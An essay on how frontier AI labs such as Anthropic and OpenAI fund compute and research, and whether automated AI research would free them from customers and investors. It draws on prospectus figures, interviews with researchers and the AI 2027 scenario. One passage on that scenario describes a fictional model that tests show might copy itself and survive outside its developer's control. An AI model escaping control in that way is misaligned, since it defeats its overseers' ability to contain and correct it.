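# Will AI labs still need customers and investors once AI does AI research?

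## How frontier AI research is paid for, and what automating it would change

A frontier lab is a company that trains artificial intelligence (AI) models at or near the highest level of capability. The best-known stand-alone labs are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude. Google DeepMind does similar work inside Alphabet, which can pay for it with advertising revenue. The resource all these labs use most is compute, the computing power needed to train models, run experiments and serve users. They buy it as chips or rent it by the hour. A stand-alone lab pays for compute with money from customers, who pay to use its models, and from investors, who expect it to have many more paying customers later. The lab therefore has a strong reason to release its models, since a model it keeps to itself brings in no fees.

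Automated AI research, in which AI systems improve AI with little or no human work, would disturb that arrangement. A lab could then use its best model to do research as well as sell access to it, and any computing power used to serve customers would be unavailable for that research. The lab might prefer to keep the model for its own use, and it might find other ways to earn money or learn to do with fewer chips. Whether any of this would free it from customers and investors depends first on how much money it gets from them now. Since October 2026, the public has known this fairly exactly for Anthropic and roughly for OpenAI.

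### What a lab sells, and where its compute goes

Both labs' income comes mainly from access sales, which means charging customers to use a model that runs in a data centre and is never handed over to them. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* (2026) reports that many of Anthropic's customers pay by the token, the small unit of text, code or image that a model reads and writes, while individuals can pay a fixed monthly subscription. Running a trained model to answer requests is called inference, and every request uses compute.

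Anthropic sells mostly to businesses. More than 11,900 customers each brought in at least $100,000 over the twelve months to September 2026, and around 250 brought in $10 million or more, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026). But five customers supplied roughly a quarter of revenue in the first nine months of the year, as Muppidi and Hirsch noted in *7 figures to figure out Anthropic’s business*, and many customers have no long-term contract and could cut their spending at any time.

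OpenAI's early growth came from consumers. It told investors in November that ChatGPT had about 100 million paying customers, or 8.5 percent of its weekly users, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026). It has shown advertisements in ChatGPT since February, and its president, Greg Brockman, now claims that businesses supply most of its revenue, according to Landymore's *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* (2026).

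Serving these customers takes less of a lab's compute than one might guess. The best evidence comes from Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus it filed with the US Securities and Exchange Commission on 26 October, before selling shares to the public. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) uses the cost lines in that prospectus to estimate how Anthropic's compute spending is divided.

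| Billions of dollars | January to June 2025 | January to June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 1.16 | 16.29 |
| Total spending on compute and infrastructure | 2.33 | 8.95 |
| of which paying customers, at most | 1.02 | 2.38 |
| of which free users of Claude, at most | 0.12 | 0.64 |
| of which training, research and internal use, at least | 1.20 | 5.93 |

Serving paying customers thus took up at most 27 percent of Anthropic's compute spending in the first half of 2026, down from 44 percent a year earlier, while research took up at least 66 percent. The research figure also includes internal deployment, the company's use of its own models, so some of the $5.93 billion was spent running Claude for its own staff.

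The split in the table is an estimate. Anthropic runs its compute as one shared pool and does not disclose how it allocates it. It tells investors that customer demand has consistently exceeded the compute available. Together with the table, this means Anthropic was already forgoing sales while most of its compute went to research and internal work, well before any model could do research on its own.

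Those sales nevertheless paid for the research. Tom's Hardware calculated that Anthropic kept 66 cents of each dollar of revenue after the costs of serving its models, partner fees and marketing. That is nearly $11 billion of its $16.29 billion in revenue, compared with at least $5.93 billion spent on research compute. By the same calculation, it kept only two cents of each dollar a year earlier, and investors paid for nearly all of the research.

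### Anthropic's accounts

Anthropic's operating loss shrank from $2.1 billion in the first half of 2025 to $693 million in the first half of 2026, according to a Wall Street Journal article carried by Mint. The net loss was far larger, at $80.7 billion, but it has little bearing on whether the company can pay its bills. About $72.4 billion of it came from a rise in the value of financial instruments that can convert into shares. Anthropic's higher valuation increased the value of what it owed the holders, and accounting rules treat that increase as a loss. The charge was not cash spent running the business, according to The Indian Express in *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026).

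Anthropic amended the prospectus on 2 November to add third-quarter figures. Revenue reached $16.96 billion, but the company went from an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter to an operating loss of $567 million (Rijo, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, 2026). Quarterly revenue growth slowed to 47 percent, after revenue had more than doubled in the second quarter (Nolan, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, 2026). Revenue was still growing, and by 31 October the run rate, which is recent revenue multiplied up to a full year, was $81 billion (Khaleej Times, *Anthropic raises record $81 billion in IPO at $1.5 trillion valuation*, 2026).

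Anthropic blamed the loss mainly on $5.0 billion of compute rented under short-term commitments and a $2.0 billion non-cash charge for a donation-matching programme. It buys most of its capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, before it knows what customers will want. Buying too much leaves it paying for idle machines, while buying too little forces it to turn customers away or rent at short notice, which costs much more per unit. It rented at short notice in the third quarter. Compute and infrastructure cost $9.86 billion in those three months, more than in the previous six, and revenue per dollar of compute fell from $2.08 to $1.72, according to Sacra, a firm that analyses private companies.

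Even so, Anthropic's operations generated $6.6 billion in cash over the nine months, according to Sacra. The company had raised $141.1 billion since its founding, and on 30 June it still held $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments. That balance had barely changed by 30 September.

Anthropic is raising more money because of what it has promised to pay. Muppidi and Hirsch cite a New York Times tally of compute and infrastructure contracts in the October prospectus that could total up to $807 billion. Some of those contracts are conditional, so the final bill could be lower. In the November amendment, Anthropic gave its own total of about $895.4 billion in purchase commitments and leases, nearly all of it for compute and infrastructure.

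About $69.8 billion of this falls due within twelve months of the end of September, and $447.5 billion before the end of 2030, according to CNN Chile's *Anthropic suma ingresos por US$ 33.242 millones a septiembre* (2026). Spread evenly, the payments due by then come to about $105 billion a year. Anthropic's October run rate would not cover that, even if the company had no staff to pay.

If a lab later wants less compute, its options will depend partly on how easily it can end these contracts. Tom's Hardware reviewed the terms of each deal. The agreements with Google, Amazon and Broadcom, each worth more than $100 billion, can be ended only if the supplier breaches the contract or one side defaults. From early 2027, either side can end the agreement with Elon Musk's SpaceXAI, worth up to $120.5 billion, on 90 days' notice. Anthropic also warned investors that its compute providers rely on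 outside lenders to acquire chips, and that capacity could arrive late, cost more or fail to arrive if that lending became unavailable.

Anthropic's customers, investors and suppliers overlap. Its share sale, which closed in November, raised about $91.6 billion from the public offering, before fees, and $26.0 billion from a private placement (Anthropic, 2026). The buyers in the placement were AMD, Broadcom, Google, Micron, Microsoft, Nvidia and an arm of the chipmaker TSMC, all of which supply chips, memory or data-centre capacity to the industry. Part of the money Anthropic raised will therefore go back to these companies as payment for compute. Google, Microsoft and Amazon, an earlier backer, also resell Claude and compete with it.

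### OpenAI's accounts

OpenAI filed confidentially for a stock market listing and has postponed it to 2027, so its figures reach the public through journalists who have seen investor presentations or spoken to people familiar with them. None of the OpenAI figures below comes from published, audited accounts. Anthropic's interim accounts for 2026 are also unaudited, but the company filed them with a regulator and is legally responsible for their contents.

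OpenAI's revenue in the third quarter was about $10 billion, roughly 50 percent more than in the second. PYMNTS cites an operating loss of $10.9 billion, while the Financial Times gave about $13.5 billion including stock-based pay, as Dina (2026) reported in *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says ‘enterprise run rate doubled’*. The two figures are probably compatible, because the smaller one matches the adjusted operating margin of minus 109 percent that OpenAI gave investors, and such adjusted figures usually leave out stock pay. On either figure, OpenAI spent more than two dollars for each dollar it took in, compared with about $1.03 for Anthropic.

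OpenAI's run rate deserves more caution than its quarterly revenue. In October the company reported a run rate of about $50 billion, which Landymore notes was $20 billion less than it had told investors a month before. The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026) cites a source who described $70 billion as a projection for the end of 2026, but that figure had circulated in September as current income.

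*OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (The Information, 2026) reports that OpenAI is on track to burn $45 billion in cash in 2026, about 80 percent more than it had forecast, and another $40 billion in 2027. OpenAI did not immediately respond when Reuters asked about the report (*OpenAI expects cash burn to surge to $45 billion in 2026*, CNA, 2026). The company expects revenue to triple over the same two years, from about $35 billion to about $105 billion.

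The Financial Times saw a July presentation, summarised by Dina, in which OpenAI projected that its free cash flow, the cash left after operating costs, taxes and investment, would total minus $278 billion for 2026 to 2030. That total is older than the December forecasts and may no longer match them. If it still held, about $193 billion of the deficit would fall in 2028 to 2030, or some $64 billion a year, and OpenAI would be planning to rely on investors more heavily after its revenue had tripled than before. Most of the money goes on compute. The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had raised its projected spending on computing power to around $750 billion through 2030.

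Raising such sums has become harder. At the start of December, OpenAI was still trying to close a $20 billion funding round. It had already scaled the round back and had given investors more time. It has no credit rating from the major agencies, so borrowing is expensive.

### How far automated research has come

Nearly all measurements of how much AI research is automated come from the labs. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic reported that Claude "leads" 26 percent of the company's AI research and development work, up from under 1 percent in February. Humans still supervise the work that Claude is said to lead. Anthropic also acknowledged that it used its own models to rate who led what. A moderate error in the ratings would not erase such a steep rise, but the 26 percent figure itself is uncertain.

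The same month, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". It defines this as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people direct the work and set the priorities. Help Net Security, a trade publication, pointed out that more than half of the successful agent tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range still needed a person to step in. OpenAI's next target is an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

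AI labs have automated writing code more than running research. Anthropic states in the amended prospectus that Claude wrote more than 90 percent of the contributions to its codebase in September. But someone must still choose which experiments deserve scarce compute and judge what the results mean. A model could write nearly all of a lab's code while people made all of those decisions.

The newest and strongest statement is in the risk factors of the November amendment, where Anthropic wrote that it "may imminently meet" a threshold in its Responsible Scaling Policy, its safety framework. The threshold is "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI", and Anthropic based the warning on internal estimates and on what it expects of future models. There are two reasons to discount the warning a little. Companies list risks in a prospectus that may never happen, because an omission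 can bring a lawsuit. A company selling shares also gains if buyers believe that its research is about to speed up, and the newsletter thezvi interprets "closing the loop", meaning AI that improves AI, as the core of the business plan in the filing.

By late 2026, AI did a large and fast-growing share of AI research at two labs, with people still in charge. Nobody has shown full automation, in which people do little or none of the work. Labs have begun to keep finished models off the market over safety concerns, as OpenAI did when it shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra.

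### Three meanings of "needing" outside money

A lab needs customers if it cannot pay its bills without sales, and investors if it cannot pay them without new capital, whether shares or loans. It may need either one only because it operates at the present scale, with compute bills in the tens of billions of dollars a year. The accounts show why these three cases should be kept separate, though people often conflate them.

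Anthropic could do without customers for roughly two years. Its cash and short-term investments at the end of September, plus the proceeds of the share sale, come to about $250 billion before fees, enough to cover its compute commitments and its other expenses at their recent rate over that period. This rough estimate assumes that Anthropic would cancel nothing and that costs would stay on schedule. Two years is a long time if automated research arrives on the labs' own timetable, but Anthropic has contracts that run to 2036.

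OpenAI needs investors now. Its revenue of $35 billion leaves a shortfall of $45 billion in 2026. Without customers, the shortfall would approach $80 billion, less whatever OpenAI saved by not having to serve them. OpenAI has far less room than Anthropic to stop selling, even if its research were further along.

A lab's ability to attract investors also depends on its customers. People who bought Anthropic's shares at a valuation of $1.5 trillion paid for profits they expect it to make later, and selling access to its models is currently the source of those profits. A lab that gave up its customers would have to offer investors some other reason to stay. Strong sales also let a lab raise money cheaply when it wants to build ahead of demand.

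Automation might matter most directly by reducing the amount of compute that research needs. If AI researchers found algorithms that got the same progress out of half the compute, a lab could in principle spend less and need less money from customers and investors. It could not cut its spending quickly, however. Most of Anthropic's large contracts require it to pay a minimum whether or not it uses the machines, so if a discovery in 2027 reduced its need for chips, it would still owe most of the bill for years. The lab could try to rent out the spare capacity, but the renters would then be its customers. A lab with better algorithms may well keep buying the same amount of compute and use it to make faster progress.

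Forecasters who expect AI to take over most AI research disagree about how much labs would still need customers and investors. Some expect labs to keep their best models for themselves, because the models will be worth more in internal use than on sale. Others think labs will need customers as much as before, because faster research will still require more compute than they could afford without them. A third forecast is that labs will move to output sales, earning money from what their models produce, such as trading profits, drugs or software, instead of from fees for using the models. The fourth is that governments will pay in place of customers.

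## The case that the best models become worth more inside the company than sold

A lab that sells access to its best model sells it to almost anyone who pays, including people who want to build a better one. This did labs little harm while models mainly answered questions and drafted text. Once a model can do AI research, though, a competitor who buys access gets the same research help as the lab and can use it to catch up. Some forecasters therefore expect labs to withhold their strongest models and use them for their own research.

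### Why a lab might stop selling its best model

It is hard to measure how much the owner of such a model gains. Fortune (2026) reported in September that OpenAI claims its agents, models that carry out long tasks on their own, produce more than three days of research output for every day its human researchers work. OpenAI made this measurement itself, and output is a loose guide to progress because agents can run many experiments that lead nowhere.

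A more useful measure is the "progress multiplier" that Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues define in *AI 2027* (2025), a month-by-month scenario in which AI overtakes human researchers. A multiplier of 3 means a lab using AI improves its algorithms, the methods that turn compute into capability, as much in one month as it would in three months without AI. *AI 2027* attributes about half of AI progress to better algorithms and the rest to more compute, so a multiplier of 3 roughly doubles the overall pace.

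Suppose a lab finishes a model that triples the pace of algorithmic progress and uses it only internally for six months, while a rival works at the ordinary pace. The lab makes 18 months of progress and the rival makes six. If the lab had sold the model from the first day, and the rival had used it equally well, both would have made 18 months of progress and the lab's lead would not have grown.

In practice the rival will have a decent model too. In the scenario, the previous generation already doubles the pace of algorithmic work. A rival with a model that good makes 12 months of algorithmic progress while the lab makes 18. Because compute's contribution to progress is unchanged, the lab gains only about three months overall. The research time a lab gains by withholding a model depends on how much better that model is than the best one a rival can buy or build.

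A rival that can buy the model might gain more from it than the seller does. Parker Whitfill, who has estimated how much a shortage of compute would limit automated AI research, gives an example in a forum thread (*Parker Whitfill's Quick Takes*). In his example, OpenAI trains GPT-6, which trains GPT-7, which trains GPT-8. A rival then uses GPT-8 to train GPT-9 and takes the lead. The rival has spent far less because it didn't have to develop GPT-7 or GPT-8. It would still need enough compute to train GPT-9, which rules out most companies but not the other frontier labs.

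Whitfill questioned the belief that self-improving AI would give the companies that build it first a lasting lead. He asked whether OpenAI had any legal or technical way to stop GPT-8 from helping competitors. In reply, one commenter suggested that labs could use their best models only internally, or limit how much inference outsiders can buy, if research agents turn out to need a lot of compute.

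A limit on usage would cost the lab much less than withdrawing the model, because most customers need far less inference than a rival running thousands of agents. But the limit would be hard to enforce for the biggest buyers. Anthropic's largest customers each spend at least $10 million a year, and a lab would have to tell purchases of that size from a competitor's research programme.

Labs also have a reason to withhold their best models because serving customers takes chips away from research. On the estimates from Anthropic's prospectus, turning away every user in the first half of 2026 would have increased the company's research compute by about half at most and cost it all its revenue. Few companies would make that trade today, but it becomes more attractive as research compute becomes more productive.

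The research agents may need only a small share of the chips. In *AI 2027*, the leading lab uses 6 percent of its compute in June 2027 to run 250,000 copies of its best agent and 25 percent to run experiments. The agents can design and code experiments faster than the lab can run them, so chips taken back from customers would mostly go to experiments.

A lab that sells a model also risks having it copied. In distillation, a developer trains one model on the outputs of another, which requires only ordinary customer access. OpenAI claims that the Chinese lab DeepSeek did this with its models, and OpenAI hides the full step-by-step working of its reasoning models so that competitors cannot train on it. Withholding a model prevents customers from distilling it, but the model can still be stolen. In the scenario, Chinese spies steal the leading lab's best model a month after the lab decides not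 to release it, so the lab loses part of its lead despite having given up the sales.

*How the AI Labs Make Profit (Maybe, Eventually)*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that a trading advantage is worth less in total as more firms share it, so a lab might earn more from a model by keeping it to itself.

### What AI researchers expect labs to do

The best evidence on how widely researchers hold this view comes from *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). Field, Douglas and Krueger invited 182 researchers and interviewed the 25 who agreed, for 40 to 60 minutes each, in August and September 2025. Seven had written papers on subjects such as recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that improves AI. Eight came from workshops at machine-learning conferences. The other ten came through recommendations from earlier interviewees and contacts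 from the ML Alignment & Theory Scholars programme, which also funded the study.

Seven participants worked at frontier labs and four had done so before. Nine were academics, five of them doctoral students, and the other five worked elsewhere in industry or at nonprofits.

The interviewers asked participants whether organisations would deploy AI models that could significantly accelerate AI research or keep them internal, and what they would use them for. Of the twenty participants who gave a clear answer, ten expected labs to keep such models internal and four expected public release. The other six gave mixed answers, three of whom thought it would vary by company.

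The paper's abstract gives a higher figure that is easy to confuse with this one. It reports that 17 of the 25 participants expected companies or governments to increasingly reserve AI systems with advanced coding or research abilities for their own use. This claim is broader because it includes models that are good only at coding, counts use by governments, and requires only a gradual shift. A participant who expected a lab to sell a weakened model and keep the full one could agree with it and still have a mixed view on release.

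Ten expected internal use and six had mixed views, which makes 16, so at least one of the 17 must have expected public release of research-capable models or taken no clear position on it. The narrower result, ten out of twenty, is the better guide to whether labs will stop selling their best models.

Field and colleagues gave Claude one anonymised transcript at a time and asked it to classify the participant's position as internal deployment, public deployment, uncertain or conditional, or no clear position. Field alone identified the recurring arguments in the transcripts, so we don't know how far a second reader would have agreed. The table shows how many transcripts contained each argument.

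| Argument | Favours | Transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| Selling the model would help competitors | Keeping it internal | 12 |
| Compute is limited | Keeping it internal | 10 |
| Release lets others copy or misuse the capability | Keeping it internal | 6 |
| Labs need revenue and investment | Public release | 10 |
| Governments would intervene | Public release | 7 |
| Some companies' business models or culture favour openness | Public release | 6 |
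| Outside specialists would find valuable uses | Public release | 4 |
| Secrets leak anyway | Public release | 3 |

These counts measure how often an argument came up, and a participant could mention one without finding it decisive. Ten people brought up financial pressure but only four expected public release, so at least six brought it up without concluding that labs would release the model.

Discussing limited compute, one former frontier-lab researcher suggested, as an illustration, that $100,000 of compute might do research that would otherwise cost $1 million in researchers' salaries. To decide whether to withhold its best models from sale, a lab would also need to know what customers would pay for the same compute.

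Government pressure is a weaker reason to expect public release than its place in the table suggests. One frontier-lab researcher predicted that the FBI would raid a lab that kept such a model to itself. Others expected transparency rules, evaluations and mandatory access for government agencies, but a lab could comply with all of those without selling the model to customers.

The sample is clearly skewed towards people who write about recursive self-improvement or know others in AI safety research. They are more likely than most to have thought about labs keeping models secret, and perhaps to expect it. Field and colleagues asked participants to recommend people who disagreed with them, which reduces the skew a little. But with only 20 clear answers, the result would change noticeably if two or three people changed their minds.

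The study also defines a research-capable model broadly, as any system able to "meaningfully contribute" to the development of frontier models. By that definition, the prediction that labs would keep such models internal has already failed, because Claude already writes most of Anthropic's code and Anthropic still sells it. The participants probably had something much stronger in mind, since the interviews were largely about AI that improves itself without human help. Labs' behaviour so far doesn't establish what they would do with a model like that.

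### Keeping the strongest model and selling a weaker one

A lab can keep its best model for itself and still sell others. One doctoral student told Field and colleagues that labs would train a large model, keep it, and distil it into cheaper ones for customers. This would save compute, and rivals could copy only the cheaper version. A commenter in Whitfill's thread similarly expected labs to sell less capable general models, strong models for narrow tasks, or products made with AI.

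*AI 2027* shows how the arrangement might work over time. Its fictional leading lab, OpenBrain, is three to nine months ahead of its competitors. OpenBrain already uses a model called Agent-1 to speed up its algorithmic work by 50 percent, but still releases it in early 2026, once several rival models have matched OpenBrain's previous one. Late in the year it adds a version that costs a tenth as much.

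In the AI 2027 scenario, OpenBrain changes course in January 2027 and decides not to release Agent-2, which triples the pace of algorithmic progress. The company publicly cites safety, because tests show that the model might be able to copy itself and survive outside the company's control. It also wants to concentrate on research. Agent-3 follows in March and also stays internal. It codes better than any human, but 200,000 copies speed up algorithmic progress only fourfold because coding is only one of the bottlenecks in research.

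Competition partly ends the withholding. In July 2027, other American labs release models close to what OpenBrain had in January, and OpenBrain responds by releasing Agent-3-mini, which is weaker than Agent-3 and costs a tenth as much but still outperforms the typical OpenBrain employee. In September, OpenBrain has Agent-4, which is better at AI research than any human, and keeps it internal. Customers can still buy AI throughout this account, but the models on sale fall further behind the ones the lab uses.

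The scenario also assumes that the lab has a large income. OpenBrain takes in $35 billion in 2026 but spends $40 billion on compute, so it needs investors even before it starts withholding its best models. FutureSearch, a forecasting company that co-wrote parts of the scenario, set out how OpenAI might reach $100 billion in annual recurring revenue by mid-2027. It expected more of the growth to come from agent services than from the API, which developers pay to use when they build on a model.

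For both the scenario and the revenue forecast to hold, nearly all of OpenBrain's growth to $100 billion would have to come from models released in 2026, while rivals were catching up, because Agent-3-mini does not go on sale until July. Actual revenue has kept pace with the forecast so far, since OpenAI expects to match OpenBrain's figure for 2026 and Anthropic's run rate is already well above it. But both companies earned this revenue while selling models at or near the frontier. Their results show that demand is large enough, but not how many customers would stay with a lab that offered them last year's model.

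### Withholding when the lead is narrow

In July 2026, the journalist Alex Kantrowitz argued for withholding the best models from sale in Big Technology's *When Artificial Intelligence Is Too Valuable To Sell*. His case does not depend on automated research. He had expected one or two labs to lead the industry, but now saw room for five, six or seven. Chinese companies publish open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and Google, Meta and SpaceX are less concerned than a stand-alone lab with profiting from AI. He concluded that this competition would push down the price of access to even the best models, and that most of the profit would go to companies with the best products or the compute to serve them.

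In Kantrowitz's account, the best strategy depends on how far ahead a lab is. A lab with a long lead should sell its model at a high markup, while labs that are level should compete on products. He saw OpenAI and Anthropic as having narrow leads, and a lab in that position might do best to keep its newest model and use it to build software that competitors cannot match with older models. He pointed to Claude Code, Claude Design and OpenAI's combined ChatGPT and coding app as signs that both companies were already moving into products.

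This is almost the reverse of what happens in *AI 2027*, where OpenBrain withholds its models while it is well ahead and sells one when rivals get close. The disagreement is about whether a lead grows when a lab uses it for research. If it does, a long lead is too valuable to share, because each month of faster research makes the next month faster still. Otherwise, a long lead is a temporary monopoly, and the lab should charge monopoly prices while it lasts. A lab that is unsure how quickly its research will accelerate could reasonably sell its best model or withhold it.

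The strategy Kantrowitz describes would also do less to free a lab from its customers. A lab that stopped selling its newest model to software companies and sold its own software instead would still need people to buy that software, perhaps more urgently, because it would first have to replace the income it had given up. Big Technology concedes that the move would probably "demolish" API revenue just as the labs were preparing to sell shares to the public, and calls the scenario unlikely. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, rejected the idea in an interview that week, saying he wanted to put AI in everyone's hands. OpenAI has since kept one model off the market, but for safety reasons.

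### Turning a research lead into cash

Faster research improves a lab's finances only when the lab sells something made with it or spends less because of it. Anyone who expects labs to withhold their best models therefore has to show that the research advantage will produce cash before the labs' bills are due. A startup founder interviewed by Field and colleagues doubted that it would. The founder thought researchers overrated the chance of secrecy because they were preoccupied with superintelligence. Labs, in the founder's view, had to raise "another $20 billion every year" and needed growing revenue to persuade investors.

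The sums have grown since then. OpenAI expects to burn more than twice that amount in 2026, and Anthropic would still owe most of its compute bill even if better algorithms meant it needed fewer chips.

How many customers a lab loses in the meantime depends on its lead over rivals. Customers without long-term contracts could leave as soon as a rival offered something better. OpenBrain has about six months before that happens, and by then it has a stronger model ready to sell. A lab with a six-week lead would start losing customers long before its extra research had produced anything to make up for the loss.

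The timing of the research gains is just as uncertain. When Kokotajlo and colleagues published their scenario in April 2025, they considered 2027 the most likely year for these events, but their median forecasts were somewhat later. In July 2025 they moved the median a year and a half later. In the scenario, OpenBrain withholds Agent-2 and starts selling Agent-3-mini six months later. If a lab acted on the original dates and the gains came a year and a half late, it would wait two years, about as long as Anthropic's cash would last without any sales.

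## The case that labs will need customers as much as before

Automating AI research would give a lab better models to sell, but it would not give the lab the hospitals, banks and insurance companies that its customers own. Some forecasters expect labs to keep relying on selling access for revenue, because most of the money a strong model could bring in depends on businesses that labs do not own and would probably run badly.

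### Why shopping centres let their units

In an online discussion of how AI labs might become profitable, one commenter asked why shopping centre owners let their units instead of running the shops themselves. Airports also rent space to coffee chains. The owner has a valuable site, the tenant knows how to sell clothes or coffee, and the owner receives part of the tenant's earnings as rent. A lab could be in the same position, since it knows how to train models and its customers know their own businesses.

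Anthropic's accounts fit the comparison quite well. Customers who spent $100 on Claude a year earlier now spend about $900, according to The Indian Express, so Anthropic has earned more as they used the model more, without having to run their businesses. It also leaves much of the selling to cloud providers such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft, whose online marketplaces brought in 48 percent of its revenue in the first half of 2026, up from 11 percent in 2023, as Financial Express reported.

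The comparison is weaker in one important respect, because a model might learn a customer's trade, whereas a landlord does not learn to make coffee by owning the building. The lab could then run copies of the model in every branch of that trade at once, a possibility the commenter allowed for. A lab would still lack the customer's licences, equipment, private records and reputation, which matter a great deal in medicine but very little in writing software. Another participant doubted that AI lab leaders could manage a pharmaceutical company, and expected them to enter software first because they already understand it.

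Specialisation also depends on a lab's staff being more useful in AI research than in other industries. At present, a lab that moves a researcher to an insurance venture loses their work on AI. If AI did most of the research, the lab could spare more people for other industries.

However, a lead in AI is short compared with the life of a good site, which stays valuable for decades. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* cites an estimate by the research institute Epoch AI that open-weight models trail closed ones by about four months. A lab that went into insurance with a better model would have roughly that long before established insurers could download something as good, and getting a licence could take longer than that. Renting the model to all the insurers at once would bring in money from the first day.

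### Erdil and Barnett on where AI's value lies

A lab that wants to earn as much as possible from AI should also care which kind of work pays best. In Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* (2025), Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett argued that research and development (R&D) contributes less to growth than most people in the industry assume, and that AI will create most of its value by doing ordinary work.

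American labour productivity, or output per hour worked, grew by about 1.9 percent a year from 1988 to 2022. Privately funded R&D accounted for about 0.2 percentage points of that. They estimated that public R&D contributed about as much, which brings the total for R&D to roughly a fifth of the growth. About half of the growth came from giving workers more equipment and buildings, and the rest came from sources such as better management and learning on the job.

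Erdil and Barnett then compared elasticities, which measure the percentage change in output caused by a 1 percent change in an input. The elasticity of US economic output to labour is about 0.6, which they put at around five times the figure for R&D. So 10 percent more labour would raise output by about 6 percent, compared with little more than 1 percent for 10 percent more R&D. Employers also spend about 20 times as much on labour in general as on research labour.

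They tested whether their numbers understate the effect of research. Even if R&D were responsible for all the growth that extra labour and equipment cannot explain, estimates by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues would imply an elasticity of about 0.3, half the figure for labour.

Erdil and Barnett concluded that labs would earn more from agents that do standard office work than from models that assist specialised scientists. They argued that most of the benefit of R&D goes to people other than the company that paid for it, whereas a company that automates a customer's paperwork can charge the customer for the work.

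Erdil has an interest in this conclusion, because he went on to co-found Mechanize, a startup that aims to automate all work, according to the notes to the podcast episode *AGI is Still 30 Years Away*. The figures come mostly from public statistics, so readers can check them. A more serious limitation is that they are averages for a whole economy. They don't show what a lab's next thousand chips would earn in each use, which the lab needs to know when deciding how to use them.

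In the forum discussion of *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, a reader asked whether solving ageing, disease and energy would not be worth more than automating ordinary work. One of the two authors replied with a more exact version of the thesis, that automating R&D alone would raise output much less than automating other labour. He did not deny that technological progress matters, but it also needs infrastructure, tools and ordinary work.

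Another reader objected that the money spent paying an AI researcher to automate one narrow task could instead go towards building 100,000 artificial researchers, who could then automate 100,000 tasks. This is a good objection, but it is about the order in which a lab should do things. A lab that automated research first would then need somebody to pay for the 100,000 automated tasks.

Erdil and Barnett also expected AI to take over a large share of ordinary jobs before it took over research, because research requires much more than reasoning. From a list of 14 tasks that medical scientists perform, they judged that six needed only abstract reasoning. Only one of those six was among the five most important tasks.

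*Will explosive growth stem primarily from AI R&D*, a reply on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives reasons why AI research might be an exception. AI researchers are expensive, so replacing them saves more money. Failed attempts are acceptable in their work, and it faces little regulation. Labs also understand this job better than any other and have years of records about it.

The evidence so far favors the reply. By Anthropic's own rating, Claude leads about a quarter of the company's AI research. Effects elsewhere are much harder to find. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey of more than 5,000 executives, nine in ten of whom said AI had not affected productivity or employment at their firms over the past three years. The survey covers a period when models were much weaker, so it probably understates AI's current effect on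 those firms. Even so, labs seem to have automated their own work sooner than their customers' work, and most of the income that Erdil and Barnett expected from broad automation has not yet arrived.

### Narrow and broad capabilities

That gap could widen. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help a model improve algorithms, from broad ones, which help it produce things of economic value. AI can speed up its own development through narrow capabilities alone, because better algorithms produce a model that is better at finding algorithms. This can continue without the model becoming much more useful to customers such as hospitals.

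The two might separate because some work is far easier to check than other work. A computer can check within minutes whether a new program runs faster than the old one, so a model can practise on such problems many times. But a company may wait a year to find out whether its new sales strategy worked, and then have only one result to learn from.

The paper measures this with a "superelasticity", which is how much the effect of better algorithms on broad capabilities changes as algorithms improve. Suppose the feedback in AI research has a strength of 1.2, where anything above 1 means that algorithms improve faster and faster. Suppose also that each 1 percent improvement in algorithms weakens their effect on broad capabilities by 0.3 percent, which is a superelasticity of minus 0.3. Broad capabilities accelerate only if the two numbers add up to more than 1, and here they add up to 0.9. The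 lab's algorithms would keep improving faster while growth in the broad capabilities its customers pay for slowed down.

A lab in that position would do remarkable research but have disappointing sales. In the model, a company's revenue pays for more compute and data, which make its AI more capable and bring in more revenue. Narrow progress contributes little to this cycle, so the lab would have to find the money for its chips elsewhere. Cunningham and colleagues add that if progress still depends on growing amounts of compute, even minor obstacles to releasing AI models would slow both revenue and further growth.

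They consider a narrow acceleration more likely in the near term than a broad one. Tom Reed reaches a compatible conclusion in *The Goodhart Singularity* (2026), arguing that automating AI research would not be enough to produce superintelligence across all domains. But the economists call their clean division a strong simplification. The easily checked tasks include much of programming, which customers already buy in large quantities. A narrow system might also discover a way for models to learn from very few examples, which could quickly make them better at everything else.

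Anthropic's prospectus offers some evidence of how broad its models' abilities are today. Cabot Wealth's *Anthropic's S-1* reviewed the filing's customer case studies and found impressive results in software, cybersecurity and life sciences, but poor ones in other industries. This is one investment newsletter's judgement, but companies choose flattering examples for a prospectus, so weak ones suggest that Anthropic didn't have many better. The company values the world's knowledge work at more than $40 trillion a year, compared with the $2 trillion it expects pharmaceutical companies to spend in 2026. Most of the market it hopes to serve is in fields where its models have proved least useful, and it can hardly improve them there without access to the work.

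### What a lab learns from its customers

Customers give a lab access to that work. They bring problems that its staff would not think of, and they show whether an answer was useful by accepting it, correcting it or giving up. They also find faults that internal tests missed. Barnes (2026) expresses some unease about this role in *Anthropic's Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects*.

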